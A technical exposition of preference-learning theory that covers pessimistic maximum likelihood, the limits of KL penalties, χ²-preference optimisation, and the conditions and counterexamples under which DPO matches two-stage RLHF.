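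The theorem assumes that the pairs are drawn at random and that the rare pair has probability $1/n$. The chance that this pair appears exactly once is about 37%, and the chance of an upset is 27%, so the chance of both is about 10%. For every $n$ above 500, the paper proves that with probability at least 0.09 the loss on fresh comparisons exceeds that of the true reward by an arbitrarily large amount. With the same probability, the greedy policy loses the full reward of 1. The risk grows with the number of rare responses. With 20 of them, each as rare as response 3, the chance that at least one wins its only comparison by luck is about 88%.

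### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The four-response dataset contains enough information to avoid the mistake. No comparison included $a_4$, but its features minus those of $a_3$ equal the features of $a_1$ minus those of $a_2$, and people compared $a_1$ with $a_2$ $n-1$ times. The data therefore show that $a_4$ is slightly better than $a_3$. They give almost no information about whether $a_1$ is better than $a_3$, and the greedy policy does not account for this difference in certainty.

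Zhu and colleagues take it into account with pessimistic MLE, which works as follows:

1. Compute the MLE $\hat\theta$ and the matrix $\Sigma$ of average squared feature differences.
2. Form a confidence set of all allowed parameters $\theta$ with $\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_\Sigma\le f$. The radius $f$ comes from the convergence theorem, so the set contains $\theta^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
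3. Give each policy its worst-case value over the set. If $\bar\phi(\pi)$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses and $v$ is a fixed baseline, this value is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\langle\hat\theta,\ \bar\phi(\pi)-v\rangle-f\,\|\bar\phi(\pi)-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

4. Return the policy with the highest worst-case value.

Like the confidence intervals for reward gaps, the subtracted term is large in directions that few comparisons probed.

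With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}}\ \cdot\ \|\bar\phi(\pi^*)-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

To see why, measure true values from the same baseline and split the loss into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

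The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$. The last bracket is the amount by which $\hat J$ overestimates the value of $\hat\pi$. It can be large for the greedy policy, but here it is at most zero because a worst case over a set that contains the truth cannot exceed the true value. This leaves the first bracket, the amount by which $\hat J$ underestimates the value of $\pi^*$, which is at most twice the penalty on $\pi^*$.

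The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the only policy whose features appear in the bound. This is single-policy coverage in a form suited to linear rewards. The same argument works with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the guarantee also holds relative to the best policy that the data cover well, even if they cover $\pi^*$ badly.

In the four-response example with $v=0$, the confidence set includes very low values of the first parameter, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ have negative worst-case values. The worst-case value of $a_3$ is exactly 0. The algorithm therefore picks $a_3$, with a suboptimality of 0.1, until there is enough data to show that $a_4$ is better. With the radius from the theorem, a universal constant of 1 and $\delta=0.05$, this takes about 50 million comparisons, mostly because the corrected $\gamma$ is about 1/290. With an interval based on the Fisher information, it would take about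 1,500.

### The choice of baseline

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so a penalty on the absolute reward of a response can be unbounded for no good reason. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Every comparison probes the difference $(0,1)$ and none probes the first coordinate. With $v=0$ and a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity added to $\Sigma$, the coverage term for the response $(1,1)$ is

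$$\sqrt{\frac1\lambda+\frac1{1+\lambda}},$$

which is about 10 at $\lambda=0.01$ and goes to infinity as $\lambda$ shrinks. With $v=(1,0)$ the first coordinate cancels, and the term is at most 1. The paper's rule of thumb is to use the most common feature vector in the data.

Subtracting $v$ does not change how any single parameter vector ranks the responses, but it does change the penalties, so it can change which policy the algorithm returns. With $v=(1,0)$, the second response has no penalty and acts as the default, and the algorithm chooses $(1,1)$ only if the data support it by a clear margin.

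### A matching lower bound

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues consider the class of problems with $v=0$ and a coverage term of at most $\Lambda$. They prove that if $d>6$, $\Lambda\ge2$ and $n$ is at least a constant times $d\Lambda^2$, every method loses at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem in this class.

The hard problems have $d/3$ prompts with three responses each. On every prompt, either $a_1$ or $a_2$ is the best response, by a margin $\Delta$. Most comparisons are between $a_2$ and $a_3$, and only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of all comparisons involve $a_1$. Each prompt therefore has about $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ comparisons that help decide between $a_1$ and $a_2$. Detecting a margin of $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ comparisons, so a learner will often choose wrongly when $\Delta$ is about $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$.

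The upper and lower bounds agree in $n$, $d$ and $\Lambda$, but not in $\gamma$. The rewards in the hard problems are small, so the lower bound does not show that exponential dependence on the reward range is necessary.

### General rewards and whole responses

For rewards that are not linear in known features, the bound in Zhu and colleagues has an extra term for the curvature of the reward function, and this term does not vanish as $n$ grows. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by building the confidence set $\mathcal C$ directly from the likelihood. It contains every reward whose log-likelihood is within about $\log(N/\delta)$ of the maximum, where $N$ measures the size of the reward class. Their algorithm returns

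$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal C}\ \big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_\mu[r]\big).$$

Here $\mu$ is a known distribution over responses that plays the part of the baseline $v$. For any target policy $\pi$, the algorithm falls short of it by at most

$$C(\pi)\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is $1/\gamma$. The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is the largest possible ratio of the error in the average reward gap between $\pi$ and $\mu$ to the root-mean-square error over compared pairs. In the linear case, a version of this result recovers the guarantee for pessimistic MLE up to logarithmic factors.

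The baseline also ensures that the chosen policy is at least as good as $\mu$, provided that $\mu$ comes from an available policy and the confidence set contains the true reward. The policy that generates $\mu$ scores zero under every reward, so the chosen policy's worst-case score is at least zero. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend setting $\mu$ to the distribution that produced one side of the comparisons. The max-min problem is computationally hard in general, but a version that turns the constraint into a penalty is feasible.

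They also prove that data can cover each step of a response without covering the response as a whole. If a policy is 10% more likely than the data distribution to choose each of 100 tokens, it is about 14,000 times more likely to produce the whole response. When people judge only complete trajectories, good coverage at each step is not enough for learning. For the worst-case reward function, the loss stays above a positive constant however many comparisons there are. A reward class with more structure can have a much smaller $C(\pi)$.

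Pessimism is unnecessary if the comparisons are broad enough. Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for the greedy policy when people compare single actions instead of trajectories. The guarantee requires that one of the two compared actions come from a distribution that covers every possible action, and that near-ties with the best action be uncommon. Covering every action is feasible when there are few options, but not when each action is a paragraph of text.

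### Ratings and comparisons

Pessimism relies on error bars that hold for rarely seen responses. Such error bars are easier to derive from comparisons than from numerical ratings, because a comparison label is either 0 or 1 and the Bradley–Terry model specifies its noise, while a rating's noise can have an unknown distribution.

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies ratings that put responses in the right order on average but distort the scale. The standard pessimistic algorithm subtracts an error bar based on the variance of the ratings. The paper shows that, with heavy-tailed noise, this algorithm can have a constant loss on arbitrarily large datasets, even under good single-policy coverage. The proof relies on bad responses that have only a few ratings however large the dataset is, so here too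 the sampling design must change with $n$. If the algorithm is given the full noise distribution, it converges.

Distortion slows learning even when every response is well covered. Suppose the average rating is the square of the true reward. Near zero, a reward difference of $u$ becomes a rating difference of $u^2$. With $n$ ratings, we can detect rating differences of about $1/\sqrt n$, so the loss falls like $n^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes 16 times as much data.

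Pessimistic MLE on undistorted comparisons has a loss bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but the bound's constant grows exponentially with the square root of the number of prompt–response pairs. With 100 pairs and rewards up to 1, this multiplies the bound by about 22,000. Most of this factor comes from a crude bound on the range of the rewards, but as stated, the theorem shows an advantage for comparisons only when $n$ is very large.

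The analysis also favours comparisons because it assumes that only the ratings are distorted. When Ji and colleagues apply the same distortion to both, the advantage disappears. For two responses with distorted rewards between 0 and 1, ratings need fewer samples than comparisons whenever the noise variance is at most 4. The case for comparisons therefore depends on the empirical claim that people compare responses more accurately than they rate them.

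### Early stopping and smoothed labels

Pessimistic MLE is hard to apply to a neural network because the network's confidence set takes a lot of computation and its rewards may be unbounded. With unbounded rewards, a single chance win can make a fitted reward infinite, and subtracting a finite penalty leaves it infinite. In a simulation by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, pessimistic MLE with unbounded rewards failed, and they suspect this was the reason.

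Early stopping is an alternative that takes little computation. The same paper proves that after one gradient step from equal rewards, the fitted gap between two responses is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). In the example where one pair is compared a thousand times and another once, response 1 has about 460 net wins and response 3 has at most one, so a single upset can't put response 3 ahead of response 1. The drawback is a bias towards responses that were compared more often. A response that wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons has 100 net wins, while one that wins 9 of 10 has only 8.

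The method the paper is named after trains for longer but also changes the labels. After each pass, it replaces every label with a mixture of the old label and the model's predicted win probability. The reward fits the data for a frequently compared pair before the labels have moved much, whereas the labels for a rare pair drift towards one half before the reward has moved. The supporting theorem holds only within a window of training time. The equations have a single fixed point, where all fitted gaps are zero, so training indefinitely would erase what the model had learned.

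### The KL penalty as a substitute for pessimism

The KL penalty, which developers already use, resembles pessimism. Zhu and colleagues say that their analysis "supplies a theoretical rationale" for it, since it keeps the policy close to the responses that the data cover. This argument is plausible when the compared responses come from the reference policy, because responses that are rare under that policy are then also rare in the data. But they do not prove it, and the KL penalty behaves differently from a pessimistic penalty.

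Consider a policy that always gives the same response, to which the reference policy assigns probability $p$. Its KL penalty is $\beta\log(1/p)$, while the statistical error in that response's reward is of order $1/\sqrt{np}$. As $p$ falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the KL penalty triples and the statistical error grows a hundredfold. More data reduces the error but leaves the KL penalty unchanged unless the developer lowers $\beta$.

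Suppose, for example, that ordinary responses have a true and fitted reward of 1, while a group of bad responses has a true reward of 0 and a fitted reward of 2. The bad group has a total reference probability of one in 10,000. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons would contain about two of these responses, so an error of that size is quite possible. With $\beta=0.1$, the KL-penalised policy gives the bad group 69% of its probability, and the average true reward falls from 1 to 0.31. With $\beta=0.2$, the bad group gets only 1.5%. The penalty can therefore prevent this failure only if $\beta$ is large enough relative to the errors in the fitted reward, and the penalty does not measure those errors.

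Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak, because the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. They propose a χ² penalty instead, which grows much faster for unlikely responses and limits this factor to the order of $1+1/\beta$ for rewards between 0 and 1. At $\beta=0.1$, the limit is about 11 instead of 22,000. They also give an example in which DPO either overfits the reward errors or is far too cautious at every value of $\beta$.

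The KL penalty looks better if it is part of the objective as well as the training method. The learner then has a guarantee without pessimism, but *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) notes the price: either all-policy coverage or a factor exponential in $1/\beta$. Zhao and colleagues, in their work on f-divergence penalties, remove that price by subtracting an error bar from the fitted reward $\hat r$ before computing the KL-optimal policy. Their proof starts from the bound

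$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac1\beta\,\mathbb E_{\tilde\pi}\big[(r^*-\hat r)^2\big],$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the KL-optimal policy for some mixture of the true and fitted rewards. Without pessimism, $\tilde\pi$ may favour overrated responses, which are the ones with large errors, so the data must cover many possible policies. If $\hat r$ never exceeds $r^*$, every error is an underestimate. Moving from the true reward towards the fitted one then shifts probability away from the large errors, and the expected squared error is greatest at $\pi^*$ itself. Coverage of the optimal policy is enough.

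*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) proves that this combination is nearly optimal at every penalty strength when each response has its own score and the learner observes noisy rewards directly. As the penalty weakens, the loss returns to the $1/\sqrt n$ rate of the unpenalized problem. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) likewise uses pessimism to remove the exponential factor in problems with many steps.

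## Theorems that give DPO an optimal policy, and their conditions

A policy with the right implicit reward is optimal, so the case for DPO depends on whether minimising its loss recovers that reward. With unlimited data, it does under three conditions:

- The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for the true reward $r^*$.
- The policy class contains the optimal policy $\pi^*$.
- For each prompt, comparisons link every response to every other, either directly or through a chain of compared pairs.

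The reference policy must also give every response positive probability, and the loss must use the same $\beta$ as the objective. Then $\pi^*$ is the only minimiser of the expected DPO loss. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result in which two-stage RLHF and DPO both reach the optimal value if the reward class contains $r^*$ and the policy class contains $\pi^*$. It assumes that both responses in a pair come from the reference policy, so every pair has a positive chance of appearing and the third condition holds automatically. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) also calls the equivalence exact for such data when the policy can be any distribution.

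### Where the proof uses each condition

Fix a prompt and write $h_\pi(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the implicit reward. If $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with probability $p$, this pair contributes

$$-p\,\log\sigma\big(h_\pi(y_1)-h_\pi(y_2)\big)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma\big(h_\pi(y_2)-h_\pi(y_1)\big)$$

to the expected loss, weighted by how often people compare the pair.

1. The expression has a single minimum, where the predicted win probability equals $p$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $p=\sigma(r^*(y_1)-r^*(y_2))$, so the minimum lies where the implicit gap equals the true gap.
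2. All pairs share one policy, so lowering the loss on one pair could raise it on another. But $\pi^*$ has the correct gap on every pair and reaches all the minima at once. Since the class contains $\pi^*$, any other minimiser must also have the correct gap on every compared pair.
3. Gaps add up along a chain of comparisons. If chains link all the responses, $h_\pi(y)-r^*(x,y)$ is therefore the same number $c(x)$ for every response.
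4. The implicit reward of $\pi^*$ also differs from $r^*$ only by a constant for each prompt. Because probabilities sum to one, no two policies have implicit rewards that differ only in this way, and so $\pi=\pi^*$.

In the three-response example, suppose people compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The DPO minimiser has $\pi(B)/\pi(A)=0.6e\approx1.63$ and $\pi(C)/\pi(B)=0.67e\approx1.81$, which gives the optimal policy, (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). The minimiser is the same even if 99% of the comparisons are between A and B. The weights on the pairs affect it only when no policy in the class can fit all the pairs.

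A restricted policy class can also link responses that the comparisons leave unconnected. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose features are $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, where people compare only the first two. If log-probabilities are linear in these features, the gap between the third response and the first must be twice the gap between the second and the first. With reward weights $(1,10)$, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, DPO then gives the third response a probability of 0.99, although it never appeared in the data. (The paper prints the weights as $(10,1)$, which would make the third response the worst.)

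Both compared responses fall below their initial probability of one third. Practitioners often see DPO lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, and here that is correct. Song and colleagues reproduced this effect in a simulation with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. The probability of the best response, which was not among those 50, rose while that of the preferred responses fell. When they removed the shared features, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but with no information about which were good.

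Online DPO, which draws new pairs from the current policy during training, has the same optimum under these conditions and can approach it more directly. Shi and colleagues analyse a sampler that mixes two kinds of pairs. In one kind, both responses come from the current policy. In the other, one response comes from a distribution shifted further from the reference policy and one from a distribution shifted back towards it. With this mixture, the gradient of the DPO loss on each prompt is approximately proportional to the gradient of the penalised value. The approximation gets worse if rewards have a wide range or the implicit reward is still far from the true reward.

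### Finite data and all-policy coverage

With finite data, the implicit gaps are only approximately correct. DPO is the reward MLE over implicit rewards, so the convergence theorem for finite classes applies to it if those rewards have a bounded range. For $N$ candidate policies, the mean squared error $\varepsilon$ of the implicit gaps on fresh pairs from the reference policy shrinks like $\log(N/\delta)/n$.

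Song and colleagues turn this into a bound on suboptimality. For any reward $\hat r$ with KL-optimal policy $\hat\pi$, they show that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{y_1\sim\pi^*,\,y_2\sim\hat\pi}\Big[\big(r^*(y_1)-\hat r(y_1)\big)-\big(r^*(y_2)-\hat r(y_2)\big)\Big],$$

averaged over prompts. Any policy is KL-optimal for its own implicit reward, so the inequality covers DPO as well as two-stage RLHF. The right-hand side is the error in a reward gap, but for responses from $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ instead of the reference policy. If neither policy makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference policy does, a pair of responses becomes at most $C^2$ times as likely. The root-mean-square error then grows by at most a factor of $C$, and

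$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ =\ O\big(C\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

For DPO, $C$ is the all-policy coverage coefficient, because the loss does not limit which policy training returns. Under the same coverage, the squared-error inequality behind the pessimistic KL results gives a bound of order $C\varepsilon/\beta$, which is tighter when $\varepsilon$ is small.

Song and colleagues also prove that DPO needs this coverage. If some response has zero probability under the reference policy, a policy can fit the data almost perfectly and still have a penalised value of minus infinity. Because the proof relies on a probability of exactly zero, it does not establish that DPO's loss must grow in proportion to $C$ when $C$ is finite.

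### Why two-stage RLHF needs less

Two-stage RLHF computes the KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy during training, so the penalty rises if the policy starts to produce responses that the reference policy would almost never give. DPO computes log ratios only on the responses in its dataset, so the same drift can leave its loss unchanged.

Suppose no fitted reward exceeds $R'$ in size. The trained policy has a penalised score, under the fitted reward, at least as high as that of the reference policy. Its penalty therefore cannot exceed its gain in fitted reward, which is at most $2R'$:

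$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \le\ \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

Song and colleagues conclude that $C$ needs to cover only the policies within this KL distance of the reference policy. The resulting bound for RLHF is never worse than the one for DPO, and it stays finite when the reference policy assigns zero probability to some responses.

When every response has positive probability, however, the improvement over all-policy coverage is small. Let $q$ be the probability of the least likely response. A policy that gives this response with probability $p$, and otherwise follows the reference policy, has a KL divergence of at most $p\log(1/q)$. Suppose rewards span an interval of width 1 and $\beta=0.1$, so the permitted divergence is 10. With $q=10^{-470}$, roughly the average probability of a 100-token response, $p$ can be about 0.009. The coverage coefficient is then about $10^{468}$,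 which is about a hundredth of its value under all-policy coverage.

Bounded rewards help much more than one would expect from the KL distance. If rewards lie in an interval of width 1, a KL-optimal policy's probability ratios are at most $e^{1/\beta}$ (about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$), and this limit can replace $C$ in the bound. The same replacement works for DPO if the implicit rewards of every policy in the class lie in an interval of width 1.

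Huang and colleagues point out that if the policy class consists of the KL-optimal policies for a given reward class, DPO amounts to fitting a reward from that class by maximum likelihood and returning its KL-optimal policy. With exact optimisation, DPO and RLHF then agree on every dataset. The separation that Song and colleagues prove therefore comes from comparing a bounded reward class with an unbounded implicit one. They justify this comparison by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's output, whereas a language model has no equally natural limit on its log ratios.

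### Adding fresh samples to DPO

Song and colleagues propose a hybrid, HyPO, that keeps the DPO loss and adds the missing penalty:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. It then generates new responses from the current policy and uses them to estimate the KL term. The new responses don't need labels or a reward model.

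The theorem for HyPO covers a constrained version, which minimises the DPO loss over policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$. This version has the same guarantee as two-stage RLHF. The practical algorithm replaces the constraint with a KL penalty of fixed weight $\lambda$. At $\pi^*$ the gradient of the expected DPO loss is zero but the gradient of the penalty is not, so even unlimited data leaves a small bias towards the reference policy unless $\lambda$ shrinks. The experiments used $\lambda$ of 0.0001 or 0.0002.

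On a Reddit summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO's summaries beat human-written references in 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO's. HyPO's divergence from the reference policy was also lower, at 49 compared with 69 for DPO. HyPO did worse than PPO, however, and was slower than DPO, taking 18 hours instead of 3 for one pass through a chat dataset.

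### A stronger penalty inside the DPO loss

The bounds so far depend on how far a policy could drift from the data. Huang and colleagues remove this dependence by changing one term of the DPO loss. Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ with $\phi(z)=z+\log z$:

$$\mathcal L_{\chi\text{PO}}(\pi)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(z_{w,i})-\beta\phi(z_{l,i})\big]\Big).$$

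Here $z_{w,i}$ and $z_{l,i}$ are the ratios for the winner and the loser, $R$ is the largest possible reward, and the clip restricts the gap to $[-2R, 2R]$.

The derivation is the same as DPO's, except that the penalty is the sum of the KL divergence and the χ² divergence $\tfrac12\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(z-1)^2]$. At the optimum, $r(x,y)=\beta\phi(z)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in the Bradley–Terry model as before. In $\phi(z)$, the $z$ comes from the χ² divergence and the $\log z$ from the KL divergence. The KL divergence is needed because the optimum under a χ² penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, and the formula for the reward fails for those responses.

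The choice of χ² comes from the way reward errors carry over from one policy to another. Let $C^\pi=\mathbb E_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$, which is one plus twice the χ² divergence. If the fitted gaps have root-mean-square error $e$ on reference data, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error under $\pi$ to about $\sqrt{C^\pi}\,e$. A penalty of $\beta C^\pi/2$ grows faster than this error, and

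$$\sqrt{C^\pi}\,e-\tfrac{\beta}{2}C^\pi\ \le\ \frac{e^2}{2\beta}$$

whatever the value of $C^\pi$. The penalised score therefore cannot overrate any policy by much, however far that policy is from the data. A KL penalty gives no such protection. If a policy moves 10% of its probability to a response with a reference probability of one in a million, $C^\pi$ is about 10,000 and the average reward error can grow a hundredfold. With $\beta=0.1$, the χ² penalty is then about 500 and the KL penalty only about 0.1.

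The guarantee concerns the average true reward $J_0$, without a penalty. It assumes that the policy class contains the optimum for the mixed penalty and that implicit reward gaps never exceed $V$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every comparison policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$J_0(\pi)-J_0(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta C^\pi+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

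The second term is the error due to caution, and the third is the error due to overrated responses. Choosing $\beta$ to balance them leaves only the first term, which depends on the coverage of $\pi$ alone. This choice requires knowing $C^\pi$, so Huang and colleagues also give one proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ that does not, but the resulting bound contains $C^\pi$ instead of its square root.

The assumption about $V$ limits every probability ratio in the class to about $V/\beta$, which resembles all-policy coverage. But the optimal policy for the mixed penalty satisfies a similar limit, so a developer can remove policies that exceed it without losing the optimum. This would not work for DPO, because its class must include the KL-optimal policy, whose ratios can be exponential in $1/\beta$.

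An example with four responses shows the difference. A safe response has reference probability one half and reward 0.5. Two rare responses have probability $1/(2n)$ each, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and reward 0. The learner knows all this except which rare response has reward 1. With probability about 14%, neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then guess wrong.

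With $n=10{,}000$ comparisons and a wrong guess, DPO at $\beta=0.01$ gives almost all its probability to the bad rare response, while χPO gives it about 0.2%. Even at $\beta=0.054$, DPO gives it half the probability. A larger $\beta$ prevents this but makes DPO slow to respond to small true differences. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt with such a difference and prove that no choice of $\beta$ makes DPO's loss shrink faster than $1/\log n$ on this family of problems, where the rare responses become rarer as $n$ grows. At that rate, halving the loss requires squaring the number of comparisons, whereas χPO's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

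The popular fix of adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss also fails on the same example. Earlier proofs for this fix assumed that the class of rewards or policies is convex, which is not true of neural networks.

χPO's advantage on the summarisation task appeared mostly under conditions that invite overfitting. After one pass at $\beta=0.05$, its win rate was 56.5% and DPO's 55.8%, within the noise. After four passes the rates were 48.0% and 38.0%, and after four passes at $\beta=0.005$ they were 51.6% and 0.5%. The implementation used a modified version of $\phi$ with two extra parameters, which Huang and colleagues tuned separately for different settings, so the comparison favours χPO somewhat. Nor does χPO converge to the same policy as DPO with unlimited data and a fixed $\beta$, because it optimises a different objective.

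### A claimed fourth condition

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the optimal policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than its rival. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, this means

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\ >\ -\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

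The proof of the population theorem does not use such a condition, and a small example confirms that it is unnecessary. In the example, the reference policy gives the better response probability 0.01 and the worse one 0.99, the reward difference is 1, and $\beta=1$. The reference log ratio is $\log(0.01/0.99)\approx-4.6$, far below the $-1$ that the condition requires.

The KL-optimal policy adds the reward difference to this log ratio, which gives about $-3.6$, or a probability of 2.7% for the better response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that response wins 73% of comparisons. The expected DPO loss, as a function of the policy's log ratio $t$, is

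$$-0.73\,\log\sigma(t+4.6)-0.27\,\log\sigma(-t-4.6).$$

It has its minimum at $t\approx-3.6$, where $\sigma(t+4.6)=0.73$. Both methods reach the same policy, even though it ranks the responses in the opposite order to people.

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of the optimal log ratio. They base their claim instead on the argument that the DPO loss always falls as the log ratio rises, so its optimum is at infinity. This is true only if every label for the pair favours the same response. In the example, 27% of the labels favour the other response, so the loss reaches its minimum at a finite log ratio, $-3.6$.

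One-sided labels are a practical problem because many datasets have a single label per pair. Hu and colleagues warn that such data can violate the assumption that every win probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. The problem does not depend on how the reference policy ranks the responses. With one-sided labels and no limit on the log ratio, DPO diverges even when the reference policy gives both responses probability one half. An unbounded reward MLE also diverges, and so does the two-stage policy trained on it. The two methods behave differently when the reward model is bounded and DPO's implicit reward is not, as in the comparison by Song and colleagues.

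Yang and colleagues also argue that vanishing gradients can trap DPO among policies that improve on the reference policy but still rank the worse response first. At the start of training, the gradient weight is one half for every pair, however bad the reference policy is. With one-sided labels in the example, the weight falls to 0.01 by the time the two responses are equally likely. Training does slow down as a result: if gradient descent acted directly on the log ratio, reaching that point would take about 38 times as long as raising the log ratio by 1. With Bradley–Terry labels, though, the optimal policy lies in the region that Yang and colleagues call undesirable, so a learner that stops at a log ratio of $-3.6$ has converged correctly.

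They estimate that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$. The reference log ratios had a standard deviation of about 47, while the reward difference divided by $\beta$ averaged 0.20. The 45.5% figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. A response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so a difference in length alone can produce a very large log ratio. And an average reward difference of 0.02 would mean that people prefer the better response only 50.5% of the time, which suggests that the reward scores are not on the Bradley–Terry scale.

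The argument does identify a limitation of the objective that both methods share. Its KL-regularised optimum is a compromise with the reference policy and need not agree with human rankings. In the example, it agrees only if $\beta$ is below about 0.22. Yang and colleagues propose a modified loss that adds a margin in favour of the preferred response, and it helped most when the reference policy was poor. With a reference model trained on rejected responses from 20% of the data, the modified method had a length-controlled win rate of 27.6% on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark, against 17.2% for DPO.

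Hu and colleagues treat agreement with human rankings as a separate goal. They call a policy BT-optimal if, in every pair, it gives the higher probability to the response people prefer, and they focus on a version whose probabilities match the proportions of human preferences. DPO can move away from such a policy. If the reference policy already gives two responses probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, matching people's choices, the KL optimum at $\beta=1$ adds the reward difference a second time and raises 0.73 to 0.88. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a broad family of losses, including DPO, cannot improve on prompts where the reference policy is poor without some deterioration on prompts where it was already ideal. Lowering $\beta$ to zero does not recover the human proportions, because DPO's minimiser then puts all its probability on the best response.

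## Counterexamples to DPO from missing and finite data

The optimal policy is the only minimiser of the DPO loss if comparisons link all the responses and the labels give each pair's true win probability. Real datasets usually meet neither condition, because a prompt has far more possible responses than anyone could compare and many datasets have only one label per pair. A policy can then minimise the DPO loss exactly and still be bad, even if the policy class contains every distribution.

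### Responses that nobody compared

A lemma by Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, describes how minimisers of the DPO loss can differ when some responses are never compared. Let $S$ be the set of responses to a prompt that appear in comparisons, and let $\pi$ minimise the loss. Any policy that multiplies $\pi$'s probability for every response in $S$ by the same positive factor $\varphi$, and distributes the remaining probability among the other responses in any way, also minimises the loss.

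To prove this, take any compared pair. Its implicit reward gap under the new policy is

$$\beta\log\frac{\varphi\,\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\varphi\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)},$$

and $\varphi$ cancels. The loss depends on the policy only through these gaps, so it does not change. The only restriction on $\varphi$ is that the probabilities in $S$ must sum to less than one. If the comparisons form several groups with no links between them, each group can have its own factor.

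In the three-response example, suppose people compare A with B an unlimited number of times and never compare C with anything. Minimising the loss fixes $\pi(B)/\pi(A)$ at $0.6e\approx1.63$ but does not constrain $\pi(C)$. All four policies below minimise the loss. The last two columns give their suboptimality if C's true reward is 2, as before, and if it is −2.

| A | B | C | Suboptimality, C's reward 2 | Suboptimality, C's reward −2 |
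|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.380 | 0.619 | 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 0.304 | 0.496 | 0.200 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 0.179 | 0.291 | 0.530 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.990 | 0.58 | 3.81 |

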